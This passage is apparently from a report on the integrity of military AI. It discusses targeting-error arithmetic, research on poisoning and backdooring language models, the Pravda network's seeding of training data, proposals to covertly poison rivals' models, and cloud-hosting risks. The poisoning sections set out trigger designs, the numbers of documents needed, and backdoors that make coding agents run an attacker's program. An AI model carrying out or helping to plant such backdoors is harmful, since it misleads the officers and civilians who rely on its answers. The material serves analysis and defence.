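Defenders of AI targeting reply that human judgement is a poor standard for comparison. B. made this argument even though he had come to think the bombing policy was disproportionate. He said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than "a soldier who lost a friend two days ago".

Plenty of evidence shows that people err. *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022), a study of responsibility in military teams that use AI, describes research by the Center for Naval Analyses, an American institute, on more than 2,000 incidents of civilian harm. The institute sorted them into twelve pathways, some involving misidentification and others collateral damage. On 29 August 2021 a US strike in Kabul killed an aid worker and several other civilians, including children. *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (2021) attributes that strike to inadequate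 information systems.

The reply answers well the claim that removing the software would remove the mistakes, but it doesn't show that Lavender made fewer mistakes than the IDF's older method. The IDF has published no error rate for that method, and a fair comparison would require applying both methods to the same people.

A system with a lower error rate can also make many more errors if it names more people. The older method produced a few dozen names. If officers had chosen 50 commanders and misidentified 20% of them, they would have made ten mistakes. A machine that misidentifies 10% of 37,000 people makes 3,700 mistakes.

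The Center for Naval Analyses proposed using AI to help prevent such mistakes, for example with software that warns a strike team when civilians have moved into the area. That software would add a check on a target people had already chosen, whereas Lavender, according to the officers, supplied the names and the army dropped most of the checks.

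## Data planted by adversaries

The doubtful labels in Lavender's training data reportedly came from the army's own developers. An adversary can also plant false material, either in a model's training data (data poisoning) or in the material it processes while in use. Language models are the easiest targets because much of their training text comes from the public web, where anyone can publish.

### The 250-document experiment

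In October 2025 Anthropic, the UK government's AI Security Institute and Britain's Alan Turing Institute, a research centre, published the largest poisoning experiment until then. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each model's training text. The documents paired a trigger phrase with gibberish to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the trigger does.

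The researchers then gave the models 300 ordinary passages, with and without the trigger, and measured how random the continuations were. A hundred poisoned documents did not reliably create a backdoor in any model. With 250, models of every size wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise, although the largest had read more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

When the researchers poisoned tuning data, the number of poisoned examples was again the most important factor. They tuned a version of Meta's Llama to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. It made little difference whether they mixed the poisoned examples with 1,000 clean ones or 100,000.

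Souly and colleagues chose gibberish for the main experiment because they could measure it without training the models further. They did not test whether such a backdoor survives the tuning that turns a base model into an assistant, or whether 250 documents could teach a more complex behaviour, such as malicious actions. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour. In a related test, a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German weakened as training continued on clean text.

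### Why a fixed number is worse than a fixed share

Earlier research assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the training text, such as 0.1%. If the attacker needs a share *s* of *N* tokens (words or pieces of words) and each poisoned document has *t* tokens, the attack takes *sN*/*t* documents, so it gets harder as the training text grows. This table applies the formula to the four model sizes, using the study's average of 1,680 tokens per poisoned document.

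| Parameters | Training tokens | Documents in a 0.1% share | Share made up by 250 documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | about 7,100 | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | about 24,000 | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | about 83,000 | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | about 155,000 | 0.00016% |

Training on more text gives developers no protection, because attackers need a fixed number of poisoned documents rather than a fixed share of the training data. A larger collection also takes in more of the web, which gives attackers more places to plant documents. Filters have to be nearly perfect, since one that removed 99% of poisoned documents would still let 250 through if an attacker had planted 25,000.

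The number of documents needed probably stays fixed because the trigger almost never occurs in clean text, so extra clean text does not contradict what the model learned about it. The finding may not extend to a false claim about a famous battle, because 250 documents would have to outweigh thousands of accurate reports.

General damage to a model does depend on the poisoned share. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) trained models on text with different shares of corruption and measured how much worse they became at predicting clean text. They found that Δ ≈ *C*ε^*a*, where Δ is the relative increase in prediction error (perplexity), ε is the poisoned share, and *C* and *a* depend on the model and the length of training. When ε is only 0.00016%, a general quality test would probably miss the damage, even in a model with a working backdoor.

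Anthropic argues that defenders keep some advantage because the attacker has to plant the documents first, and the defender can then inspect both the dataset and the finished model. It also thinks getting documents into a training set is harder than writing enough of them.

### Follow-up experiments in 2026

In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how often text planted in the comment sections of other people's websites would reach training data. They simulated the attack on stored copies of web pages. About 3.4% of pages had comments, 72% of planted comments survived the conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of those passed the quality filters. An attempt on a random page therefore had a 0.13% chance of success. At that rate, getting 250 documents through would take about 190,000 attempts, which Graf and colleagues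 consider feasible with automated posting. Text planted in online adverts did not get through, because crawlers don't collect it.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a backdoor could cause harmful behaviour and whether it would survive later training, two questions the 2025 study had left open. They poisoned 0.1% of the text used to train three small models, then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that run commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make an agent download and run an attacker's program.

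The backdoor survived. When the trigger was a company's name in a file path, the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, ran the malicious command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of test prompts. The rate was 52% for the middle model and 13% for the smallest. When the trigger was a rare string of symbols, the largest model's rate was only 10.5%. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on ordinary tests of ability, so those tests would not have exposed the backdoor.

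But a 0.1% share in this experiment meant about 500,000 documents. When Hu and colleagues used 2,500, ten times the number in the gibberish study, the rare-string attack worked on 1.4% of prompts in a single training run. So 250 documents can't be assumed to be enough for every kind of backdoor. All three models were also trained on the same amount of text, so the experiment can't show whether the number of documents or their share mattered.

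Other results suggest that clean training can remove some planted behaviour. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a backdoor that made models comply with harmful requests. Poisoning about 90 of the 4,500 refusal examples used in tuning (2%) was enough to plant it. A later round of clean preference training, in which a model learns which of two answers people prefer, deactivated it. Hu and colleagues' backdoor survived the same kind of training. The results may differ because those preferences were about refusing harmful requests, which the first backdoor affected directly and the second did not.

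Graf and colleagues also trained models to favour one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus, without any trigger. After tuning on clean data, the smallest model kept about 40% of the slant, and one with 709 million parameters kept less than 15%. The slant was therefore less likely to last in larger models, even though they were easier to backdoor. An army that tunes a commercial model on its own clean documents may remove a planted slant, but it can't count on removing a backdoor.

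### The Pravda network

The best-known real attempt to influence language models is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites that the French government agency VIGINUM exposed in February 2024. The network had more than 190 sites and published over 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on a multilingual model whose developers filter these sites out of their training data. The network seems mainly intended to flood language models' training data rather than attract human readers. Researchers call this "LLM grooming".

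Some of the network's output has reached Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use as training data. According to *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), an audit by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), the archive held 37 of the network's English-language articles in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. Each monthly release of Common Crawl contains roughly two billion items.

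DFRLab concludes that training data "has already been compromised" and cites the 250-document study as a reason for alarm. Comparing those 250 documents with the forty thousand Pravda articles is misleading, because the study's documents taught models to respond to a phrase that appears nowhere else, while Pravda's articles make claims about subjects that other outlets also cover. Developers may also filter out the Pravda articles before training.

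To find out what Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had absorbed, DFRLab gave it the first sentence of known articles and let it continue. The model reproduced almost word for word a 2023 article by the Russian state broadcaster RT about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine, which Common Crawl had archived at least 17 times. It could not reproduce articles from another Russian propaganda site with nearly 10,000 archived pages. The test could not cover Pravda because most of its articles are newer than the model. The RT result shows that state propaganda can get into a model's parameters. It doesn't show that the model would repeat the claim when answering a question, because the test prompt already contained the start of the claim.

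### Why two audits disagreed

In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten leading chatbots on 15 false claims that the Pravda network had spread. It put each claim to every chatbot in three ways: as a neutral question, as a question that assumed the claim was true, and as a request from someone who wanted to spread it. About 33% of the 450 answers repeated the false claim.

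*LLMs Grooming or Data Voids?*, a study by Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues published later that year in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review, found much lower rates. About 5% of answers from four chatbots repeated disinformation, and 8% referred to Pravda sites, often with a warning that the source was unreliable. The references came mainly in answers to narrow questions that reliable outlets had barely covered. The researchers attributed them more to these gaps, which they call data voids, than to successful manipulation of the models.

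The choice of questions can account for most of the difference. Two-thirds of NewsGuard's prompts pushed the chatbot towards the false claim, and the false claims it tested all came from the network's own output. Suppose, using rates invented to match the audits, that a chatbot repeats falsehoods in 3% of answers on well-covered subjects and 40% on subjects that only Pravda covers. The same chatbot would repeat falsehoods in about 5% of its answers if 5% of a test's questions were on subjects that only Pravda covers, and in about 33% if 80% were.

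NewsGuard's figure is therefore a poor estimate of what ordinary users see, but it helps show what happens when someone asks about a claim that only propagandists have written about. Military staff may ask such questions more often than the public does. Few reliable reporters cover a skirmish in a small village, so an officer who uses a chatbot with web access to find out who holds the village could encounter a data void.

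Neither audit shows that Pravda poisoned any model's training. Chatbots that search the web can repeat an article within seconds of its publication, and a link to a Pravda page in an answer is a sign that the chatbot found the claim through search. Putting the same question to the same model with search switched off would help show whether a claim came from training or search. DFRLab points out that an operator can block a site from live search at once, but that doesn't help if the model has already learned the claim.

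Blocking works only for known sites. *The next election influence campaign will target your AI chatbot* (Johnson, October 2026) describes a coordinated network of fake local news sites in 14 US states that targets AI crawlers and chatbots. A filter that examines the text could catch sites missing from the blocklist. *SWARM* (2026) provides data for building such a filter. It contains 2,183 search results in nine languages, which trained coders labelled for whether they support any of 20 pro-Kremlin narratives.

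### Corrupting data as a military strategy

Bresnick and Probasco argue in *The Data Is the Target* (2026) that the rise of AI analysis makes it possible to use data corruption as a military strategy. Armies have long tried to deceive each other, but a false entry in a shared system such as Svod can mislead every unit that uses it.

They also warn that planting false data could mislead civilians. Iran has reportedly used commercial AI models to find and target American bases. If the United States planted false information online to mislead those models, civilians who asked them about the same places could get false answers too.

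*Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025) proposes that the United States secretly corrupt the training data of rivals such as China and Russia, so that their models more often misidentify American equipment or misread the battlefield. The paper was written by Major Aaron Conti, an Army lawyer, and published by the Lieber Institute, a centre for the law of war at the US Military Academy. Conti argues that even if the rivals kept using the models, they would trust them less and decide more slowly. The operations would be covert action under Title 50 of the US Code, which requires a presidential finding and notice to Congress, and could begin in peacetime.

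Conti considers an insider the surest but riskiest way to deliver the data. Conti suggests that such access is possible, noting that over 90% of Chinese AI doctoral students who come to the United States stay after graduating. That figure weakens the case, because people who stay in America aren't working in Chinese military laboratories.

The legality of data poisoning depends on its purpose. In the Lieber Institute's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume*, the law professors Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen examined sabotage of the data that China uses to develop AI. They think poisoning is unlikely to count as a use of force, which the UN Charter forbids with few exceptions. It could still be an unlawful intervention if its purpose was to coerce China in matters that international law leaves to each state. They found little state practice to guide their analysis, and say they are not advocating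 such operations.

Their conclusion fits an operation that slows a research programme better than one that corrupts a weapon. If a poisoned targeting model sent a missile into a hospital, it would be much harder to argue that the operation fell short of force. Conti acknowledges the danger and recommends triggers that work only in clearly defined military situations. But the attacker can't test the adversary's finished model, and a trigger can work in cases beyond the planted examples. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, the trigger worked just as well on file paths that had never appeared in the poisoned documents.

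Conti also acknowledges that an adversary might keep using a damaged system and blame the United States for the civilians it killed. Conti considers the United States particularly vulnerable to retaliation because its military relies on open-source, commercial and foreign datasets. Poisoned data on the public web could also harm American models directly, since developers in both countries can collect the same pages.

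### Which military models are exposed

Language models trained on the public web are the most exposed, because an attacker can poison them without access to a military network. They include the commercial chatbots on GenAI.mil. Reviewers reportedly found one of these, Grok, more susceptible to poisoning than other models. In *Mind the Gap*, Khlaaf, West and Whittaker (2024) criticised the use of commercial models for surveillance and targeting. They also warned, according to Defense One (2024), that adversaries could easily game such tools. The later experiments support this warning for simple hidden behaviours, though none used a military product.

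Decision-support systems can also take in planted material while in use. An enemy could fake the social media posts in Rosen and Anderson-Samways's example. War on the Rocks warns that US planners increasingly depend on social media and online news to understand civilian populations, and that AI-generated content could flood both.

A closed archive of sonar recordings or drone video is harder to poison, because the attacker would have to recruit an insider, compromise a supplier or break into the network. But an enemy can still place decoys in front of the sensors, much as Russian patrols can create false advances in DELTA. Recordings of those decoys may later become training data.

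No one has publicly confirmed a wartime case of an enemy poisoning a military model's training data. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) says it is unclear whether the Pentagon has already had this problem in its own systems. The article also says the UK AI Security Institute found hostile content in the training data of widely used models, but in the 250-document study the researchers planted the content themselves, in training data for models they had built for the purpose. The lack of a confirmed case is only weak reassurance, because a good backdoor doesn't show up in ordinary tests and an army that found one would have reason to keep quiet.

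### The May 2025 guidance on data security

In guidance issued in May 2025, the NSA and its partner agencies advised organisations to use reliable data sources and to record where each item came from in a signed log that lets people add entries but not change old ones. They also recommended encryption, access controls and digital signatures on every authorised revision.

Another defence is the cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a file's contents, which changes if anyone alters the file. Hashes are useful for datasets that consist of web addresses, because an attacker can buy an address when its registration lapses and replace the content there. If the dataset's compilers published a hash of each original item, developers can discard any item that no longer matches its hash.

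The guidance recommends countering poisoning itself by screening data for anomalies before training, asking suppliers to certify that their datasets and models are free of known malicious material, and comparing the outputs of several models. Comparing outputs helps only if the models learned from different data, which is also true of the three chatbots on GenAI.mil.

Hashes and signatures prove that nobody has changed a file, but not that its contents are true. A Pravda article that a crawler copied correctly will pass both checks. The gateways that armies place between open and classified networks have the same limit. Blake, who works for a company in the gateway business, recommends in *As the U.S. Military Integrates Artificial Intelligence, Data Integrity is Top Priority* using them to reject data with the wrong format or with values outside an accepted range. A false troop count in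 the right format and a plausible range would still get through.

Hu and colleagues suggest restricting what an agent may do and checking its commands before they run, a defence that doesn't depend on finding the poisoned data. This could stop an agent from downloading an attacker's program, but it would not catch a model that slightly underestimates an enemy's strength, because there is no suspicious command to block.

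## Cloud hosting of military models

An adversary who can't add false data to a model's training set might attack the computers that run the model. For most large military models, those computers belong to a commercial cloud company, which rents out storage and processing power in its own data centres, so the model's answers also depend on that company's employees, software and buildings.

### Why commercial clouds run the models

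Training a large language model, or running it for thousands of users at once, takes far more processors than most military bases have. The US government began moving out of its own server rooms before such models existed. Its Cloud First policy encouraged agencies to use commercially managed systems, according to WTOP's *America 250* (2026). In 2018 the Pentagon conceded that its "multiple disjointed and stovepiped information systems" lagged far behind its growing reliance on data and AI, according to *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026). In 2022 it awarded a contract worth up to $9 billion to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google, Microsoft and Oracle. The Army now requires its commands to buy all new unclassified and secret-level cloud services through that contract, ExecutiveGov reports.

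The companies that build the leading models also offer them through these clouds. Kahn (2026), in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, reports that the US military ran Claude on AWS for some intelligence work. To run the same model on its own machines, an army would need the vendor's permission, the hardware, and people who could maintain the model and the hardware.

### What an impact level certifies

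Impact Levels 4 and 5 cover the Pentagon's most sensitive unclassified data, including material that directly supports military operations. Level 6 covers data classified as secret. According to a government description quoted by the news organisation ProPublica, a loss of "confidentiality, integrity, or availability" of the unclassified data could cause severe or catastrophic harm. Data loses confidentiality when an outsider reads it, integrity when someone wrongly changes it, and availability when its owner can't reach it.

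To qualify, a cloud company has to show how it vets its staff and controls their access. The level therefore describes the service that hosts a model, and a chatbot hosted at Level 5 could still give incorrect missile ranges.

A certificate is also only as reliable as the information the reviewers had. Dudley and Burke (2026), in *Federal Cyber Experts Thought Microsoft’s Cloud Was “a Pile of Shit”*, describe how reviewers at FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for federal agencies, examined a large Microsoft product in 2024. The reviewers had not found a break-in, but they complained of a "lack of proper detailed security documentation" and did not know enough to say whether the product's defences worked. The programme authorised it anyway.

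Military software developers tend to complain that approval takes too long. Carroll (2026) reports in *Outpaced* that critics call the federal process slow and duplicative, but also ineffective. It can be both slow and ineffective because reviewers can spend months collecting documents without learning who maintains the servers.

### Theft, alteration and loss of service

Stealing data or a model from the cloud usually changes nothing that a user can see. In 2023 Chinese hackers got into the cloud mailboxes of senior US officials and downloaded about 60,000 State Department emails. A government review board blamed security lapses at Microsoft. The original emails stayed in place, so a model that used them afterwards would have given the same answers as before. Theft can still do harm later, because an enemy with a stolen copy of an image recogniser could test decoys against it in private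 until one worked.

An intruder who alters a model's stored data, system prompt or parameters can make it give a false answer that looks like any other. Changing one grid reference in a stored record would affect only the answers that used it. Editing the system prompt could affect every user, as Grok's failures showed. Changing the parameters takes more skill, because a crude edit would make the model noticeably worse at everything.

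When a service goes down, the user may get an error message, which at least makes the failure clear. Some systems instead fall back on the last map they downloaded or on a smaller model stored nearby. Suppose each enemy vehicle has a 20% chance of moving in any hour. Six hours after the connection drops, only about 26% of the vehicles (0.8⁶) will not have moved. An officer who knows the map's age can allow for that. If the software doesn't show the map's age, the outage can mislead the officer in the same way as false data.

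### Microsoft's engineers in China

ProPublica revealed in July 2025 that Microsoft had used engineers in China for nearly a decade to help maintain Pentagon cloud systems that held data at Impact Levels 4 and 5. Pentagon rules limit work with such data to US citizens, nationals and permanent residents. Microsoft worked around these rules by hiring Americans with security clearances, called digital escorts, to enter the engineers' commands.

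An engineer in China would take on a support request, meet an escort on a video call and send instructions, which the escort pasted into the government's system. One contractor's team of about 50 escorts handled hundreds of these exchanges a month. The contractor had advertised an escort job that started at $18 an hour and mainly required a security clearance. Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who worked on the scheme, said that if someone ran a harmful script named "fix_servers.sh", the escorts "would have no idea". He also thought the engineers could disrupt only a limited range of systems.

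Microsoft replied that its workers abroad had "no direct access to customer data or customer systems". The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs the Pentagon's networks, said much the same and added that the department used escorts only in some unclassified environments. The claim is true in that an American typed the commands, but this protects the systems only if someone understood what the commands would do. Microsoft's automated code reviews and internal check on support requests are better safeguards, though the company would not explain how the internal check works.

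Microsoft also said that it had told the government about the escorts. But a copy of its security plan obtained by ProPublica mentioned neither its operations in China nor foreign engineers, so a reviewer who relied on that plan could not have assessed the risk. The government had another chance to catch it in 2024, when a former employee of the contractor complained to a Pentagon hotline. DISA's inspector general passed the information to the agency's management and then closed the case.

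In July 2025 Microsoft stopped using engineers in China to support the Pentagon's cloud systems. The following month, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a "letter of concern" to the company and an investigation into whether the engineers had "put anything in the code that we didn't know about" (ProPublica). The Department of Defense's *Pentagon Halts Chinese Coders Affecting DOD Cloud Systems* adds that an outside auditor would review the code the engineers had submitted. New rules in September banned support staff based in China and required escorts to understand the technology they supervise (ProPublica). In December Congress wrote the ban into law and extended it to people from Russia, Iran and North Korea. Engineers in other countries can apparently still work under escort, although Hegseth had said that no foreign engineer should ever have access.

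The case is good evidence that people within reach of Chinese intelligence had an opportunity to tamper with a Pentagon cloud, but nobody has shown that an escorted engineer altered a model's answer or attacked the Pentagon's systems at all. When the ban became law, the department did not respond to ProPublica's question about the status of its investigation and audit. The published reports also do not identify a military AI model on the systems the engineers maintained.

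If a model had been there, an auditor might not have found a change to it by reading the code, because a model's parameters are billions of numbers that make no sense to a human reader. The auditor would have had to compare the file with the vendor's original copy.

### The Army's battlefield prototype

Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) is the US Army's new platform for planning operations, tracking its own forces and sharing battlefield data. Anduril, a maker of drones and military software, won a $100 million contract to build a prototype with Palantir, Microsoft and others. The prototype relies on a cloud service run by Palantir.

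On 5 September 2025 Gabriele Chiulli, the Army technology official responsible for authorising the prototype, wrote in a memo that it should be treated as "very high risk". "We cannot control who sees what, we cannot see what users are doing," Chiulli wrote, according to Stone (2025), in *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk'*. The prototype let any authorised user open every application and all the data, whatever their clearance, and did not log what they did. It also ran other companies' applications that the Army had not assessed. One had 25 serious code vulnerabilities, and three others each had over 200 vulnerabilities that still needed assessment. Chiulli also criticised an apparent "rush to get capabilities into the system without actual oversight", as quoted by Collins (2025), in *Army Discovers, Immediately Resolves NGC2 Cybersecurity Risks*.

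Anduril called the memo "an outdated snapshot" and said that normal development had already dealt with the problems. Palantir said that nobody had found vulnerabilities in its platform. This is consistent with the memo's counts, which concern other companies' applications, but it doesn't answer the complaint about access and logging. The Army's chief information officer, Leonel Garciga, told Stone in early October that developers had fixed many faults within days or weeks and that he thought faults remained in only one application. Collins's headline, that the Army resolved the risks "immediately", is a slightly stronger claim than Garciga's.

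Prototypes are built partly so that testers can find such faults, and the memo suggests that someone checked for them. But Anduril wrote on 30 September that soldiers had already fired 26 live howitzer missions with the software, so a changed coordinate could have sent a shell to the wrong place.

No report says that anyone changed the prototype's data or output, but without a log, the Army had little means of finding out. Stone does not say whether users could edit everything they could see. If they could, someone with one stolen password could have falsified a record, and investigators could not have traced the edit.

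By August 2026 the platform had grown to more than 40 applications from over 60 vendors. Army officials told Axios (*How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future*, 2026) that every application now goes through code scans and a risk assessment before it enters the system. In a recent test, monitoring software detected unusual behaviour in one application and automatically isolated it while staff investigated. Chiulli had found this kind of check missing. The officials did not say whether the application was compromised.

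Soldiers in the same series of tests lost access to parts of the platform because of poor connections, and some kept maps on whiteboards as a backup. GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026) reports that the Army wants NGC2 to work both with and without the cloud. In its evaluation of an early 2026 test, the Army found the communications links resilient but noted that the test had not fully stressed them. It did not review the system's vulnerabilities or test how the data layer behaves with a weak or jammed cloud connection, leaving both for later events. The Army plans to give NGC2 to 11 divisions and four corps by the end of fiscal year 2032.

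### Drone strikes on Amazon's data centres

Iranian drones "directly struck" two AWS data centres in the United Arab Emirates in the first days of the 2026 war, according to a company statement quoted in Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). Another drone landed near a third centre, in Bahrain, and damaged its infrastructure. Banking, payment and delivery services failed across the region. Drone activity disrupted the Bahrain centre again later in March, according to The Nation Thailand's *AWS Bahrain data centre disrupted amid war-linked drone activity*. The article cites Reuters for the claim that no military action had previously disrupted a major US technology company's data centre.

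Cloud companies protect customers against local failures by dividing each region into availability zones, separate data centres that back one another up. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that the strikes took out two of the three zones in the UAE at once, which defeated the standard recovery plans. Those plans assume that zones fail independently. If each of three zones were down 0.1% of the time for unrelated reasons, at least two would be down together for about a minute and a half a year, but that estimate doesn't apply when an enemy targets all three.

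In September, AWS announced that it could not restore data held only in one of the UAE zones, as Haranas (2026) reported in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*. The Bahrain region was effectively offline, with damage in several zones. AWS had moved customers towards other regions, but customers were responsible for keeping their own remote copies, and those who had none in another zone or region lost their data.

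Iran's Fars News Agency said that Iran had attacked the Bahrain site to learn what role such centres play in supporting "the enemy's military and intelligence activities". AWS declined to comment. Kahn writes that outsiders do not know whether the strikes affected US military computing. He adds that the Pentagon's cloud networks run on the same infrastructure as banks and ride-hailing apps, which would make an effect more likely. But the military keeps much of its sensitive data on separate infrastructure, according to Toh and Ayoub, and a model used by officers in the Gulf could have been running in Virginia.

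The strikes destroyed civilian data and interrupted civilian services, but there is no report that they changed a military model's answer. If a military model did lose its connection, its users probably got no answer or an old one.

Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, pointed out that an attack can also take a whole data centre offline by destroying some of its cooling units, without hitting the servers. Forces in the Gulf can use a model hosted in Virginia only while the link to it works. Seventeen undersea cables pass through the Red Sea, where Houthi forces had renewed their threats.

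### Whether anyone has changed a model's answers this way

No public case shows a military model's answers changing because someone tampered with the cloud that hosts it. *The Pentagon’s AI Rush Is Creating a Security Weakness* (2026), an opinion article sharply critical of GenAI.mil, concedes that the platform's rollout has not led to a catastrophic breach, but argues that each new user, password and software connection gives an intruder another way in.

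How reassuring this is depends on how likely someone would be to notice an alteration. If each alteration had a 10% chance of discovery, ten separate alterations would all go unnoticed about 35% of the time. As with data poisoning, a military that discovered one would probably keep it secret. Even the escort scheme, a staffing arrangement with job advertisements, lasted almost ten years before the public, and apparently most of the Pentagon, heard of it.

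Alteration is probably rarer than theft, because changing records can cause an error that leads investigators to a spy who could otherwise have kept reading for years. An adversary with access to a targeting system would do better to wait and use it at the start of a war. This is an inference from incentives, and no one has documented such a plan. If it is right, a lack of known tampering in peacetime is weak evidence of what would happen in a conflict with China, whose hackers have already stolen data from American clouds.

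### Few suppliers

The Pentagon's main cloud contract has four suppliers, and many of its programs run on only one of them. According to Toh and Mullins's *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (2026), the military mostly rents its AI, so it has limited control over the models and the data that feed them. Palantir owns the Maven Smart System, which taxpayers paid to develop, and licenses it back to the military. In June 2026 the Army chose Anduril, still in partnership with Palantir, to lead the common data layer of NGC2 (U.S. Army, *Army and industry align on common data baseline*, 2026). A fault at one of these companies could therefore affect several systems that officers might otherwise check against one another.

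Switching is slow, as the Pentagon's long effort to remove Claude showed. In that dispute, an appeals court worried about a vendor's influence over its own model. A cloud host has comparable power over every model it hosts.

Supporters of commercial clouds argue that the military would protect its systems less well on its own. The big companies employ more security specialists than any base could, watch for attacks around the clock and repair a flaw once for all their customers. Government data was also vulnerable before the move to commercial clouds. Around the time Microsoft was designing the escort scheme, an attack attributed to Chinese state hackers exposed the personal details of more than 22 million people, most of them applicants for US security clearances.

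AI that finds software flaws has made the comparison more complicated. Anthropic gave Microsoft early access to its Mythos model, which found 90 critical flaws in Microsoft's SharePoint software in April 2026 alone, faster than Microsoft's engineers could fix them (Dudley, 2026, *Anthropic’s New AI Model Can Identify More Software Bugs Than Ever*). The backlog is alarming, but a military base that runs SharePoint on its own servers has the same flaws and has to install the repairs itself once Microsoft releases them. Microsoft has since begun to offer government customers a similar scanning tool, as Phillips (2026) announced in *Codename MDASH comes to Azure Government*. The tool should help them, though Phillips is describing a product that Microsoft sells.

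Moving military models to a large shared cloud can reduce the average number of commands hit by intrusions but make the worst case more severe. Suppose 20 commands each run their own servers, with a 10% chance of a serious intrusion every year. On average, two commands suffer one each year. If all 20 move to a shared cloud with a 2% annual chance of an intrusion that reaches every customer, the average falls to 0.4 commands a year, but any such intrusion hits all 20 at once. The commands could cope with two separate intrusions more easily than with losing every planning tool at the same time, especially since an enemy would choose when to attack.

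Real clouds separate their customers, so most intrusions would not reach all of them. The separate servers would not be fully independent, since they would probably run software from the same few companies. The example still shows that a better-defended system is not necessarily safer to depend on.

### Signatures, logs, copies and local fallback

Signing the model is the most direct protection against tampering. The vendor signs a hash of the parameter file, much as the NSA guidance recommends for training data, and the server checks the signature each time it loads the model. The signature should also cover the system prompt and settings. An administrator with full control of the server could switch off the check, so military staff need to be able to run it themselves.

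The Pentagon's September 2025 rules require cloud companies to keep access logs that record each foreign engineer, the escort, the commands they ran and the settings they changed. In Erickson's example, a log containing only the line "fix_servers.sh" would not show what the script did, so the log must also store the script's contents. Those engineers and escorts must not be able to edit the log, and someone who understands the commands has to read it.

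A separate copy of the data should be far enough away that one attack can't reach both it and the original, and preferably held by a different supplier. Copies that update instantly protect against a drone strike, but an intruder's false edit reaches them within seconds. Keeping dated versions solves this because staff can compare today's target record with last month's and restore the older one if nobody can explain the difference.

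For local fallback, a unit carries computers loaded with a smaller model and recent data. The screen should show which model is in use and how old its data is. Units also need to practise with the cloud switched off, or they will discover the weaker model's mistakes in combat. Local fallback increases the risk of theft, since an enemy who captures a command vehicle may also capture the model and its data. Encryption and loading only the data needed for the current mission both reduce that risk.

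## Three civilian cases of altered or misread data

Civilian agencies and hospitals leave more evidence of distorted data than armed forces do. In three cases, researchers or reporters could compare old files with new ones, read a tool's instructions or check a model's alarms against what happened to the patients.

### Renamed columns in US health data

In July 2025 The Lancet published a study by Janet Freilich, a law professor at Boston University, and Aaron Kesselheim, a professor of medicine at Harvard. They examined 232 US health datasets that federal agencies had edited in the first two months of President Trump's second term (Galvin, 2025, *Trump officials ‘secretly’ changed US health data in ‘gender ideology’ crackdown*). The agencies had substantially altered 114 of them (i-Base, *US government has altered scientific datasets since 20 January*). In 106 they had replaced the word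 "gender" with "sex". The agencies acknowledged changes in only 15 of the altered datasets.

Freilich and Kesselheim found the edits by comparing each dataset's description with a copy in the Internet Archive, according to The Journalist's Resource's *Government health datasets were altered without documentation, Lancet study shows*. They compared only the wording, so they could not tell whether anyone had also changed the underlying figures. Many datasets had no archived copy, and the share of altered ones may be different across federal data as a whole. In one example, the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) published a table on veterans' use of health care in 2021. The table went online in 2022 and stayed unchanged until March 2025, when the department renamed its "gender" column "sex".

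The likely reason for the edits is Executive Order 14168, which Trump signed on 20 January 2025. It requires agencies to use "sex" and not "gender" in "all applicable Federal policies and documents" (Federal Register (2025)). The health department cited this order and another on diversity programmes to explain changes to its websites, according to KSL's *US health websites, datasets taken down*. Agencies had not explained the dataset edits when the study appeared, but the new wording closely matches the order.

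The government holds that the old wording was false and that the order corrects it. A court made the CDC, the US public health agency, restore a page, which carries a notice saying that it "does not reflect reality". In about a quarter of the altered datasets, the descriptions had used both words for the same information, and the edits did make them consistent.

The effect on a model depends on what the column records. The new name is more accurate if clinics had always entered a patient's sex. But if a survey had asked people for their gender, the new name is wrong, and a researcher who trusts it is "going to get a wrong answer", as Freilich put it. When a model is trained on data from before and after the change, software that looks for a "gender" column may treat the value as missing in every later record, and a developer who merges the two columns makes the model treat them as the same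 variable.

Changing a survey question does more damage than renaming a column. Mother Jones' *Trump's Minions Have Quietly Disappeared Most Federal Data on Gender Identity* (2026) reports that Trump's executive orders affected more than 500 federal databases, nearly three-quarters of them because of Order 14168. Most of those changes removed gender identity options from forms and left only "male" and "female".

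Suppose, using invented figures, that 2% of people used to choose one of the removed options, and that 20% of them had been in a suicidal crisis, compared with 5% of everyone else. On the new form they have to answer "male" or "female", which raises the average rate for those two groups from 5% to 5.3%. A model trained on both periods would learn that men's and women's health had worsened, although nobody's had. It would also miss the people at highest risk, and testing it on new data could not reveal this because that data no longer identifies them. Nobody has publicly traced a model's error to these edits.

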